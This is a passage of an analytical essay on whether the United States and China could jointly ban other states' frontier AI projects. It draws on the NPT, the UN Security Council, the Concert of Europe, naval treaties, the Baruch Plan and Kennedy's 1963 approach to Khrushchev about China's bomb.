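# Joint great-power suppression of other states' AI projects: feasibility, resistance and legitimacy

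## What a joint US–Chinese ban on other states' AI projects would be

A few proposals in AI policy would have the leading AI powers, in practice the United States and China, jointly prevent every other state from building the most advanced AI systems. No such arrangement exists for AI. The usual model is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, despite being enemies in most other respects.

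Suppose that a middle power, meaning a state with real economic or technical weight that is not among the leading powers, does not want to depend on American or Chinese AI and starts to train a large model of its own. It bought the chips legally, the data centre is on its own territory, and it has signed no treaty that forbids the work. The training run will use about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations by which engineers measure the size of such projects. A few weeks into the run, the American and Chinese ambassadors visit the foreign minister together and tell her to shut it down.

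At least one published plan would forbid a run of that size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit all training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for anything above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. So the middle power is only trying to do what a private firm has already done.

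If a government refuses to comply, the plan is for members to apply increasing pressure, starting with export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, then visa bans and economic sanctions, and finally any other means they have of disrupting the work.

### Condominium, alliance, concert

An arrangement like this is called a condominium. In the narrow legal sense, a condominium exists when two or more states exercise joint sovereignty over a territory (Samuels, *Condominium Arrangements in International Practice*, 2008). The term comes from the Latin for joint lordship, and the idea goes back to Roman rules on undivided joint property.

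Political writers use the word "condominium" more loosely. *A Condominium Without Commitments*, Nadtochey's essay on US–Russian relations, adopts the scholar Coral Bell's wider sense of an informal understanding in which powers tacitly accept each other's spheres of interest and so keep the balance between them steady. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'Condo' on the Gulf* applied the word in 1990 to Washington and Moscow, which were pushing an embargo on Iraq through the United Nations Security Council. More recently, The National Interest's *Two Cheers for Yalta* raised the possibility of a US–Chinese "shadow condominium" in a crisis over Taiwan.

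For AI, the useful meaning is joint control by two or more powers over matters that belong to third parties, in this case who may build frontier AI. A frontier project is an effort to train systems at or near the most capable level yet reached. A third party is any state outside the group that makes and enforces the rules, even if it is friendly with a member. Japan, India and Russia would all be third parties to a US–Chinese ban.

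This requires more of the two powers than Bell's version does, in which each can respect the other's sphere by keeping out of it. To stop the middle power's training run, both have to pressure the same country at the same time, and that country may well be an ally of one of them.

An alliance differs from a condominium because its members make their promises to each other. The earliest condominium with a surviving detailed record also included an alliance. In the thirteenth century BC, Ramses II of Egypt and the Hittite king Hattusilis III ended a long war with a treaty in which, as Samuels recounts, they pledged to help each other if any third party attacked. They also agreed to cooperate in subduing delinquent subjects, most likely in Syria. This second agreement was a condominium because the two kings were jointly managing people who were not parties to the treaty.

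A concert is a standing practice by which great powers consult and act together to manage the affairs of a region or the world. According to E-International Relations' summary of the theorist Hedley Bull, great powers manage their relations with one another for the sake of order and exploit their preponderance over everyone else, either in concert or alone. A concert deals with whatever problems arise, while a condominium is a claim to control one defined thing. The members of a concert could run a condominium as part of their business, and in principle two powers that agree on almost nothing else could run one too.

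Hersch Lauterpacht, one of the leading international lawyers of the twentieth century, suggested that a condominium may be practicable only between states that already get on, and that such states will usually find a simpler solution first. Samuels thinks lawyers have dismissed the idea too early, though he agrees that condominium fails as a quick fix. In a territorial dispute, the simpler solution is generally to draw a border. Supporters of an AI ban could reply that a border would not protect them, since they believe a dangerous system threatens everyone wherever it runs. That explains why the two rivals might want joint control, but it doesn't show that they could manage it.

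The last contrast is with a treaty that any state may join and that gives every member the same duties and the same say over changes. Depending on its design, a US–Chinese ban could impose unequal duties or give states an unequal say over changes.

### An exclusive ban and a general halt

Proposals for joint control take two forms. The United States and China could keep building frontier AI while barring everyone else from doing so (an exclusive ban), or they could stop too and enforce the halt on all states (a general halt).

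The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* uses nuclear specialists' distinction between "horizontal" nonproliferation, which keeps weapons from spreading to new states, and "vertical" nonproliferation, which limits the arsenals of states that already have them. In these terms, an exclusive ban on AI projects is only horizontal, while a general halt is both.

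An exclusive ban is more often implied than worked out as a plan. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, comes fairly close to such a plan. It considers a world in which states deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, and it favours adding agreements on shared interests such as nonproliferation. Possible measures include coordinated export controls, security requirements and restrictions on open-source models. The agenda leaves the question of how countries would jointly enforce these measures to future research. The arrangement also falls short of a true exclusive ban, because the leading powers would face the threat of sabotage too.

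The draft agreement with the 10²⁴ threshold sets out the general halt in full. Under it, the United States and China lead a coalition whose members all stop advancing towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, and the two leaders keep the means to check on each other independently. The same limit applies to every member, but Washington and Beijing have more say because they are the initial members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council can grow, though Scher and colleagues want few parties involved in changing the terms, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. They expect nearly all other states to join once their governments understand the risk, with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure as further inducements. If they are right, the arrangement would amount to joint US–Chinese rule chiefly over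 states that refuse, or that join because refusing would leave them worse off.

The United States and China have most of the frontier AI developers, but a halt limited to those two countries would leave developers elsewhere free to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. They also hold that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so one determined state outside the agreement could defeat its purpose.

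Under an exclusive ban, the United States and China give up nothing themselves, but every other country must accept lasting inferiority in a technology that the two governments themselves consider decisive. A general halt is easier to defend to the foreign minister in the example, but it requires both governments to forgo what they are competing for, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

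### What the nuclear treaty requires

Both designs borrow from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the product of more than twenty years of argument over how to control the bomb. The treaty sorts the world into two classes by date. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet that test: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it may have built since. Five of the articles do most of the work:

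- **Article I** forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help or encourage a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them.
- **Article II** is the counterpart for everyone else. Non-nuclear-weapon states may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.
- **Article III** requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, on all their peaceful nuclear activities. It also forbids every member to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply.
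- **Article IV** affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits members to share equipment and knowledge for it.
- **Article VI** commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.

Under Article III, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that nobody is diverting material from peaceful use to weapons. The article requires these inspections only in non-nuclear-weapon states. The supply rule also has its own institution, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. Supply controls like these are relevant to AI because advanced chips, like enrichment equipment, come from few places. Scher and colleagues rely on that narrow supply chain to track new chips.

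Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to pursue them. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear-armed states will work to get rid of their weapons. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), a critical essay on the regime and its supporters, argues that this disarmament never happened, and that leaders of non-nuclear states saw early on that the rules could keep them permanently subordinate. India, which has never joined, made that complaint throughout the Cold War. The essay quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who said the treaty had become "a simple demand to the nuclear weapons have-nots to remain so." Still, the great majority of states signed, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

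An exclusive ban on AI would resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with Articles I and II, which bar the spread of nuclear weapons, but without Article VI, which commits parties to pursue disarmament negotiations. A general halt would be closer to an NPT in which the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had stopped building weapons on the day they asked others to abstain. Either would also need some version of Article IV, which protects the peaceful use of nuclear energy, since few governments would give up AI altogether. The plan by Scher and colleagues allows the use of existing AI systems and of specialised ones such as self-driving cars.

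The analogy with the NPT fails in one important respect, because the NPT binds only states that have agreed to it. India broke no NPT obligation when it tested a bomb, because it had never joined, and even a member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The middle power with the training run has signed no AI treaty, so a ban that covers it needs some other source of authority.

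### How the Security Council binds states

The United Nations Security Council can already impose duties on states that object to them. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter of 1945, all members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. A government gives this consent once, when it joins. The NPT names no penalty for a breach, so the great powers have gone to the Council when they wanted to legally compel a state over its nuclear programme.

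The UN Security Council first determines under Article 39 of the UN Charter that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting economic relations, communications and diplomatic ties. If it considers these inadequate, Article 42 allows it to use air, sea or land forces, including for a blockade. Article 48 lets it decide whether all members or only some must carry out the action. These powers are not limited to nuclear weapons, so the Council could in principle declare that a training run threatens the peace.

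A ban imposed through the UN Security Council would, like any non-procedural decision, need votes in favour from nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members could veto it by voting against. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Abstaining is not a veto, so a permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain, according to the United Nations' *Voting System* page, and the resolution still passes if nine others support it. In 2020 the Council adopted resolution 2504 with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* from The Procedure of the UN Security Council.

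To get a ban through the UN Security Council, the United States and China would need seven more votes, and Russia, France and Britain would each have to at least abstain. The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain when the Council is trying to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on sanctions or force. Any of the three could therefore veto measures against its own laboratories or those of a friendly state. France, where the AI company Mistral has its headquarters, might well want to. At most, then, the Council could impose a binding ban on the 188 UN members that have no veto. Even that would require the acquiescence of Russia, France and Britain, which the two powers would presumably also like to restrain.

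Washington and Beijing could instead bypass the Council and use their own export controls, sanctions and threats. The two ambassadors' visit was presumably a step of this kind. In deciding how to respond, the minister will want to know whether the two powers can agree on a ban and keep agreeing when the offender is a friend of one of them, whether they can enforce it, and whether other countries would comply if hers did or keep building in secret. She will also want to know whether, even if the ban would work, the two governments have any right to order her to comply.

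## 1815–1945: great powers managing other states, and why their arrangements failed

The minister's first question was whether two rivals can agree on whom to coerce and keep agreeing. European governments faced this problem from 1815, when the powers that had beaten Napoleon decided to manage the continent's affairs together. Their arrangement, the Concert of Europe, worked well for perhaps thirty-five years and has been the usual model for joint management by great powers ever since.

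### How the Concert worked

In a secret clause of the First Treaty of Paris, in May 1814, Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia reserved for themselves the right to redistribute the territory they had taken from Napoleon's empire. The smaller states nevertheless sent delegations to the Congress of Vienna, expecting to argue their claims. Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, recounts that the four could find no acceptable way to tell the delegates that they alone would make the decisions, so they bargained informally and had a wider committee approve the results. The French minister Talleyrand presented himself as the small states' defender but dropped their cause once the four admitted France to their meetings.

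In November 1815 Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia signed the Quadruple Alliance, which committed them to meet periodically to discuss their common interests and the peace of Europe. France formally joined them in 1818. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) lists 26 meetings that historians generally count as part of the Concert. The Concert had no permanent staff and almost no written procedure. Its central rule was that no power would change Europe's borders without the others' consent, or at least without consulting them. The members also took care never to humiliate one another in public.

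Small states mattered to the Concert partly because, as Müller explains in *The Concert of Europe*, unrest in a small country tended to draw in the large ones, which then clashed as they competed for influence there.

Belgium nearly set off a clash of this kind. The 1815 settlement had put the Belgians under the Dutch king, and in 1830 they revolted. Russia and Prussia leaned towards the king and France towards the rebels. The five powers met in London, decided on a separate and permanently neutral Belgium, and sent ultimatums to both sides. They also pledged not to use the affair to gain territory or exclusive influence. When the Dutch attacked in August 1831, a French army drove them back, and the other powers approved on condition that it then went home. According to Slantchev, France sought a small border adjustment but settled for the demolition of several forts when Britain objected.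 A second French invasion and a British blockade forced the Dutch out of Antwerp the following year.

The five powers imposed a settlement that neither party had chosen. They could do so because the other four were able to make the power that had sent troops withdraw them.

### The quarrel over Troppau

In July 1820 a revolution in Naples forced King Ferdinand I to promise a constitution. ERC SECURE's *Congress of Troppau (1820)* describes the great powers' fear that the revolt would spread through Italy and end in a general liberal uprising. Austria, which dominated Italy, had the most to lose. A revolution had broken out in Spain earlier that year, and one in Portugal soon followed.

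In a cabinet paper of May 1820, the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, wrote that the alliance's purpose had been to free the Continent from French military domination, and that it was never meant as "an Union for the Government of the World" (reproduced in The Age of George III, *Castlereagh's State Paper of 1820*).

Ministers from Austria, Prussia and Russia met at Troppau, in Austrian Silesia, and in November 1820 drew up a protocol without first telling the British and French envoys. Under the protocol, a state whose government had changed through revolution would drop out of the European alliance if the change threatened other states. The powers would try to bring it back peacefully and, if that failed, by force.

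Castlereagh replied on 16 December. His despatch, which survives in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Journal des Conférences*, contains most of the objections one could now make to a joint ban on other states' AI projects. He found no authority for the protocol in any treaty. He argued that the allies had taken special precautions against France in 1815 because of the war they had just fought, and that this gave them no claim over the rest of Europe, including states that had fought on their side. If the claim was to rest on consent, the other states would have to join voluntarily. Castlereagh doubted they would, and asked what would become of those that refused.

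Castlereagh then asked whether the great powers would accept the rule for themselves. If they did, each would be opening its territory to foreign armies whenever the others judged it necessary. British law forbade the king to bring in foreign troops without Parliament's consent, and Castlereagh said no minister could advise the king to accept such a principle.

He also thought the policy would backfire, because states that feared intervention might form counter-alliances, and new constitutional governments might arm themselves and turn more radical. He did not want Britain to share moral responsibility for what he called "a General European Police".

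Castlereagh still accepted, in his circular of January 1821 (printed in Hansard as *Circular Despatch to His Majesty's Missions at Foreign Courts*), that a state could interfere where another's internal affairs seriously endangered its own security. But he rejected a general rule agreed in advance. He preferred that the state most directly threatened act on its own responsibility, after assuring the others that it did not seek territory. He thought Austria might well have such a case in Naples, and he promised British neutrality.

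The eastern powers went ahead at Laibach early in 1821, endorsing action against the Neapolitan constitution. In March an Austrian army restored Ferdinand to absolute rule, and Austrian troops stayed until 1827.

The Congress of Verona discussed Spain in late 1822. Castlereagh had killed himself that summer, and his successor, George Canning, had less patience with congresses. Russia wanted a joint intervention. Britain helped to prevent that, but the eastern powers supported France in acting alone. The British papers in Hansard describe the refusal to join in as "an objection of principle not of degree", so France could not win Britain over by proposing something milder. In April 1823 a French army of nearly 100,000 men crossed the Pyrenees, and by October it had freed King Ferdinand VII from the constitutional government. Britain remained neutral, after warning France not to occupy Spain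 permanently, attack Portugal or take Spain's American colonies.

In both countries, a single neighbour did the enforcing while Britain stood aside. Castlereagh had recommended something close to this, although the eastern powers justified it with the doctrine he had rejected. The powers never agreed on a general right to coerce, but in practice they let each other act within spheres of influence.

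### From 1848 to the Crimean War

Some historians date the Concert's end to this quarrel. Lascurettes thinks that is too early, since the powers went on to reach settlements on Belgium and Greece, and he dates the decisive damage to the revolutions of 1848. They forced Prince Metternich, the Austrian minister and last of the system's founders, from office. The new leaders had little experience of working together and depended more on public opinion at home, where cooperation with a hated foreign regime was hard to defend. As more governments broke the rules for short-term gain, the others had less reason to keep them.

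The Crimean War began with a dispute between France and Russia over the rights of Christians in the Ottoman Empire. In July 1853 Russia occupied two Ottoman principalities on the Danube to press its demands. Diplomats in Vienna drafted a compromise, but the Ottomans insisted on changes and Russia rejected them. Britain and France entered the war against Russia in March 1854. The peace of 1856 barred Russia from keeping warships on the Black Sea, an exceptional restriction on a great power. Russia repudiated the ban in 1870, when France was losing a war to Prussia and could not enforce it.

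According to Slantchev, the settlement had a weakness from the start. It rested on a fixed distribution of territory, and technology changed what that territory was worth. In 1815 Prussia received lands on the Rhine that it hadn't particularly wanted, and they later became the basis of its industrialisation. The settlement also left out the Ottoman lands, where Britain and Russia were most likely to come into conflict. An AI agreement that assigned each party a share of today's computing power could similarly become outdated.

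### Did the Concert restrain anyone?

Scholars disagree about whether the Concert restrained the powers or they would have held back anyway. The answer determines what the US and Chinese governments would need to have in common for a joint ban.

Robert Jervis and Paul Schroeder both think the restraint was real. Jervis argues that a concert forms after a great war against a state that tried to dominate the rest, because the winners dread another such war, are used to working together, and meet often, which makes cheating harder. Schroeder goes further, arguing that statesmen came out of the Napoleonic Wars with new ideas of what they owed one another, and that Britain and Russia could have dictated to everyone else but mostly chose not to.

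Slantchev doesn't think anyone's preferences changed. On his account, the settlement at Vienna gave Britain and Russia enough that they didn't want to upset it, and it left France and Prussia in positions where any attempt to take land would hurt several powers able to resist. Enforcement didn't depend on a sense of duty, because everyone knew that the states with most at stake in a particular case would act.

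In *The Myth of the European Concert* (1998), Korina Kagan examines the great powers' behaviour over the Ottoman Empire between 1821 and 1841. She finds ordinary competition and little sign that the Concert's norms or meetings constrained any of them.

To distinguish between these views, one would look for occasions when a power could have gained by breaking the rules and see what, if anything, stopped it. If it held back only when others threatened it, this favours Slantchev. If it passed up a safe gain and its officials wrote privately of obligations to the other powers, this favours Schroeder. If Jervis is right, restraint should have weakened as the memory of the war faded. If powers took what they could, regardless of what they had said at the last conference, Kagan is right.

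The Greek revolt against the Ottomans in 1821 is a good test because Russia had an excuse to intervene and no coalition was going to fight to stop it. Austria threatened only to withhold moral support, and Britain only to stay neutral. Tsar Alexander I still held back. Slantchev argues that Alexander valued the European settlement, which had given him most of Poland, more than anything he could take from the Ottomans. That may be true, but it is hard to distinguish from Schroeder's view, since a ruler who thinks the system is worth preserving will often behave like one who feels bound by it. Alexander's successor, Nicholas I, inherited the same settlement and went to war with the Ottomans in 1828. I would expect a change of tsar to matter less if the distribution of territory were the main restraint on Russia.

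The crisis of 1839–1841 fits Slantchev's account better. France backed Egypt's ruler, Mehemet Ali, against the Ottoman sultan, and the other four powers signed a convention against him without France. France mobilised close to half a million soldiers. When the four did not give way, King Louis-Philippe forced out his chief minister and accepted the result. *Defensive Realism and the Concert of Europe*, which examines four crises between 1814 and 1848, finds that the balance of power did much to restrain Russia, Prussia and especially France, but that all three also passed up gains that a greedier state might have tried for.

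Kagan's evidence comes from the Ottoman Empire, at the edge of the system, where the powers often disagreed about whether the Concert's rules applied at all. Her findings are therefore a better guide to how little the Concert achieved there than to what it achieved in Belgium.

Self-interest seems to explain most of the great powers' restraint, with habit and the character of particular rulers explaining the rest. This is fairly encouraging for joint action by Washington and Beijing, because they wouldn't need to like each other. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, observes that Jervis's definition seems to rule out building a concert to prevent a great-power war, because it requires the war to come first. On Slantchev's account, a ban could work without a prior war, but only if each government lost more by letting a friendly state build the banned AI than by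 stopping it.

### The Sudan: joint rule on paper

A condominium can also fail because one partner takes it over. An Anglo-Egyptian army reconquered the Sudan in 1898, and in January 1899 Britain and Egypt agreed to govern it jointly under both flags. A governor-general would hold supreme civil and military command. Egypt's ruler would appoint him on Britain's recommendation and could dismiss him only with Britain's consent.

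Every governor-general of Sudan was British. Britain had occupied Egypt since 1882, so one of Sudan's two sovereigns already controlled the other. Joint title still let Britain run Sudan without annexing it, and it kept out the special courts and legal privileges that other European powers enjoyed in Egypt. Egypt also covered much of the early cost.

In November 1924 Egyptian nationalists in Cairo assassinated Sir Lee Stack, the governor-general of the Sudan, and Britain ordered Egyptian troops out of the Sudan. In law, Britain and Egypt still ruled the territory jointly under their 1899 agreement, to which the Sudanese had not been a party. Egypt denounced the agreement in 1951, and the Sudan became independent in 1956.

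The United States and China are far more evenly matched than Britain and Egypt were. Still, equal legal rights would not by themselves give them equal control. If one supplied most of the inspectors, or most of the chips the rules depended on, the other would have reason to worry that it would end up with less control, as Egypt did.

### The Washington Naval Treaty: ranking the navies

After the First World War the leading naval powers tried to limit each other. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 capped the total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, that each of five powers could keep:

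| Power | Capital-ship tonnage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The treaty ranked its members but gave them no joint authority over other states. The five could not use it to stop the Soviet Union or Brazil from building a battleship. The closest it came to regulating outsiders was a rule that barred members' shipyards from building foreign warships that exceeded the size and gun limits the members had accepted for themselves. The treaty resembles the part of a proposed general AI halt in which the leading powers restrain each other, with a small control on supply to other states.

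Japan's negotiators had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage, which their naval planners considered the minimum for defeating a fleet that had crossed the Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions and knew that it would settle for 60 per cent. Japan accepted that ratio, and in return the United States and Britain agreed not to add fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan fairly strong in its own waters. Many of its naval officers still regarded the ratio as a national insult.

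The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers and other ships, and the resentment grew. By 1934 Japan was demanding the same upper limit as the United States and Britain, which neither would accept. On 29 December it lawfully gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, using the treaty's own withdrawal procedure, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

### Roosevelt's policemen and the veto

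The closest historical precedent for an exclusive ban is a plan that Franklin Roosevelt described to the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in Washington in 1942. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps China would keep their arms after the war and act as the world's policemen. Other countries, France included, would disarm, and inspectors would check that they had. If one of them threatened the peace, the policemen would blockade it and, if that failed, bomb it.

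Roosevelt explained the idea to Stalin at Tehran in November 1943. Stalin replied that the small states of Europe would dislike it, particularly the authority it gave China over them. Over the next year American planners put the policemen inside an organisation that other states could join, with an assembly for all members and a council led by the great powers. Lascurettes notes that Roosevelt used the Concert as a guide in designing what became the United Nations Security Council.

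The four governments negotiated a draft at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, in 1944. They agreed that each permanent member should have a veto, but Moscow wanted it to apply even to disputes in which that member was involved. At Yalta, in February 1945, the three main allies agreed that a permanent member involved in a dispute could veto only enforcement. Castlereagh had asked whether the great powers would accept for themselves the coercion they planned for others. They plainly would not, since each permanent member could veto enforcement against itself.

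Fifty states met at San Francisco in April 1945 to agree on the UN Charter. Australia's external affairs minister, H. V. Evatt, led the smaller states against the veto. They sent the great powers a list of 23 questions about how it would work, and Australia proposed an amendment to stop it from applying to the peaceful settlement of disputes. The amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. An American delegate, Senator Tom Connally, told the conference that it could kill the veto but would be killing the Charter too, and he tore up a copy to make the point. In the final committee vote on the veto formula, only Cuba and Colombia voted against, and 15 states abstained.

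The small states did win a provision for a conference to review the Charter, and a promise that the General Assembly would consider holding one after ten years. The conference has never taken place, and any amendment would still need ratification by every permanent member.

The veto at least kept the great powers in the organisation, but Lascurettes thinks the Concert worked better with a looser procedure. At Vienna in 1815 Prussia wanted all of Saxony, and the other powers pressed it to accept less than half. With a formal veto, Prussia could have blocked the whole settlement.

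### Comparing the breakdowns

The powers' disagreement over whom to coerce did relatively little damage in 1820. Britain could stay out of Naples because Austria could suppress the revolution there alone, and a Neapolitan constitution did not threaten Britain. Such disagreement would be harder to tolerate in an AI ban. If China refused to act against a friendly state's project, American pressure alone might not stop it, and on the assumptions behind the ban, that one project could endanger both China and the United States.

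Arrangements that gave states unequal status failed when the inferior party was strong enough to leave. Russia repudiated the Black Sea restrictions after fourteen years, and Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty after nearly thirteen. Egypt stayed in the Sudan arrangement for half a century, mostly because it was too weak to leave, and the small states at San Francisco signed a Charter that many disliked. So a ban might last a long time even if weak countries resented it. It would be more fragile if it gave either Washington or Beijing the smaller share, or if an excluded state such as India became powerful enough to ignore it.

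Diverging interests did the most damage on matters the original bargain had not covered, such as the Ottoman Empire, which the Vienna settlement left out. Domestic change then made the differences harder to manage, because the leaders who had made the bargain were no longer in office to defend it. Even in office, they were often unpopular at home. Onlookers reportedly hissed at Castlereagh's coffin in 1822, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, a few weeks after he had secured ratification of the London naval limits.

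## 1946–1968: from a rejected plan for joint action against China's bomb to the Nonproliferation Treaty

A year after defending the veto at the San Francisco conference, the United States proposed an exception to it. Bernard Baruch, a financier and the US representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June 1946.

### The Baruch Plan

Baruch wanted an international authority to own or manage every nuclear activity that could contribute to a bomb, from uranium mining onwards, and to license and inspect the rest. Only the authority would have been allowed to research atomic explosives, according to a summary held at the Eisenhower Library and published by ICAAD, an advocacy group. Once the controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member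 of the Security Council could veto the punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch said, in a speech quoted in a July 1946 news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of ratifying the treaty. Any control system would stay under the Security Council, with the veto intact.

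Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and hand over its nuclear industry while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone knew whether inspection worked.

On 30 December, the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a cable that day, the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) listed Gromyko's objections, including his claim that removing the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the plan soon failed.

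Another Soviet diplomat, Andrei Vyshinsky, later gave a fuller account of the objections. According to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, he said the authority would be an "international trust" that the United States would dominate through a reliable voting majority, and that it could paralyse the development of many countries. He had a point about the majority, since most UN members sided with the United States on most questions in 1946. The United States would therefore have given up much less than the Soviet Union by waiving the veto.

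A fairer plan might have failed too. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, and the documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. A general halt to frontier AI would face the same problem if either the United States or China thought it was behind when the halt began.

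### Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952 and France in 1960. China was next. Moscow had helped the Chinese programme in the 1950s, but it stopped in 1959 and withdrew its specialists in 1960, as the two communist governments fell out.

President Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified files to reconstruct his efforts to prevent it. On 22 January 1963 he told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the nuclear test ban talks with Moscow was to halt or delay China's programme. Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, wrote to him the next day suggesting a bargain. Harriman reasoned that the Soviets feared a West German bomb as much as the Americans feared a Chinese one, so Washington and Moscow could jointly restrain both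 countries, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary."

The Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States might make China accept a test ban. In April they replied with options ranging from propaganda, blockade and sabotage to a tactical nuclear strike. They thought open force was unrealistic because China might sign under pressure and then cheat, and because American action alone would invite retaliation. They wrote that Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered.

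Moscow would want something for its help, most obviously an end to the multilateral force, a planned NATO fleet of nuclear missiles in which West Germany would have a share. In May, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, proposed a private talk about China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin complained about the fleet and would not discuss China. Kennedy raised the idea of giving up the fleet, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

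Some officials were still confident. In June, William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told a White House meeting that with Soviet agreement the United States could deal with China, if necessary by "an accidental drop on their facilities." The government cut that phrase from its published record but later declassified it, and the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, printed it.

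Harriman went to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban. On the 15th Kennedy instructed him to find out what Khrushchev thought about holding back China's nuclear programme, and whether he would act against it himself or "accept U.S. action". Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said a China with nuclear weapons would become more restrained, because whoever lacked them shouted the loudest.

*Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (Hughes, 1963), a memorandum by the State Department's intelligence chief, argues that Moscow strongly opposed a Chinese bomb and had already done nearly everything it could, short of drastic measures, to slow China down. But Khrushchev thought a serious Chinese arsenal was many years away, and he doubted that China would test a device within a year or two. He also had to protect his reputation among other communist parties,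 which might have turned to Beijing if word got out that he was discussing with the Americans how to coerce a fellow communist state. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter ideological talks in Moscow.

Khrushchev had an easier way to put pressure on China in any case. In a *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* of 18 July, Harriman suggested that Khrushchev meant to isolate China by getting as many other countries as possible to sign the test ban. A few days later, Harriman added that the Soviets wanted the pressure to seem to come from other countries, particularly poor ones. The Soviets cared so much about France because Khrushchev could hardly single out China while France also refused to sign.

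The Chinese government had protested to Moscow three times about Soviet talks with the Americans on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. In August its ambassador in Warsaw told his American counterpart that the test ban would let the nuclear powers consolidate their monopoly, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963).

### Did Kennedy mean a military strike?

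Historians disagree about what Kennedy meant by "action". The historian Gordon Chang, who first published evidence of the approach in 1988, thought Kennedy was seriously considering force, and Burr and Richelson agree. McGeorge Bundy, also writing in 1988, said it had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent." The historian Lawrence Freedman thinks Kennedy had no particular plan in mind and was not pressing for a strike.

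Bundy's version is hard to accept in full. He had led Kennedy's work on the subject, so he was not a neutral witness, and there certainly was planning. On 31 July, four days after Harriman reported Khrushchev's refusal, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack on China's nuclear sites. Foster recalled in 1964 that Kennedy used to wonder aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy them.

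But governments plan for many things they never do, and Kennedy could be sceptical of concrete schemes. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed commando raids with American transport. Kennedy asked whether it was possible to fly 300 to 500 men to somewhere as remote as Baotou, in northern China, and whether the Chinese would shoot the planes down. I think the evidence shows only that he wanted to know whether Khrushchev would tolerate a strike, and that he kept the option open.

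### Why the United States let China test

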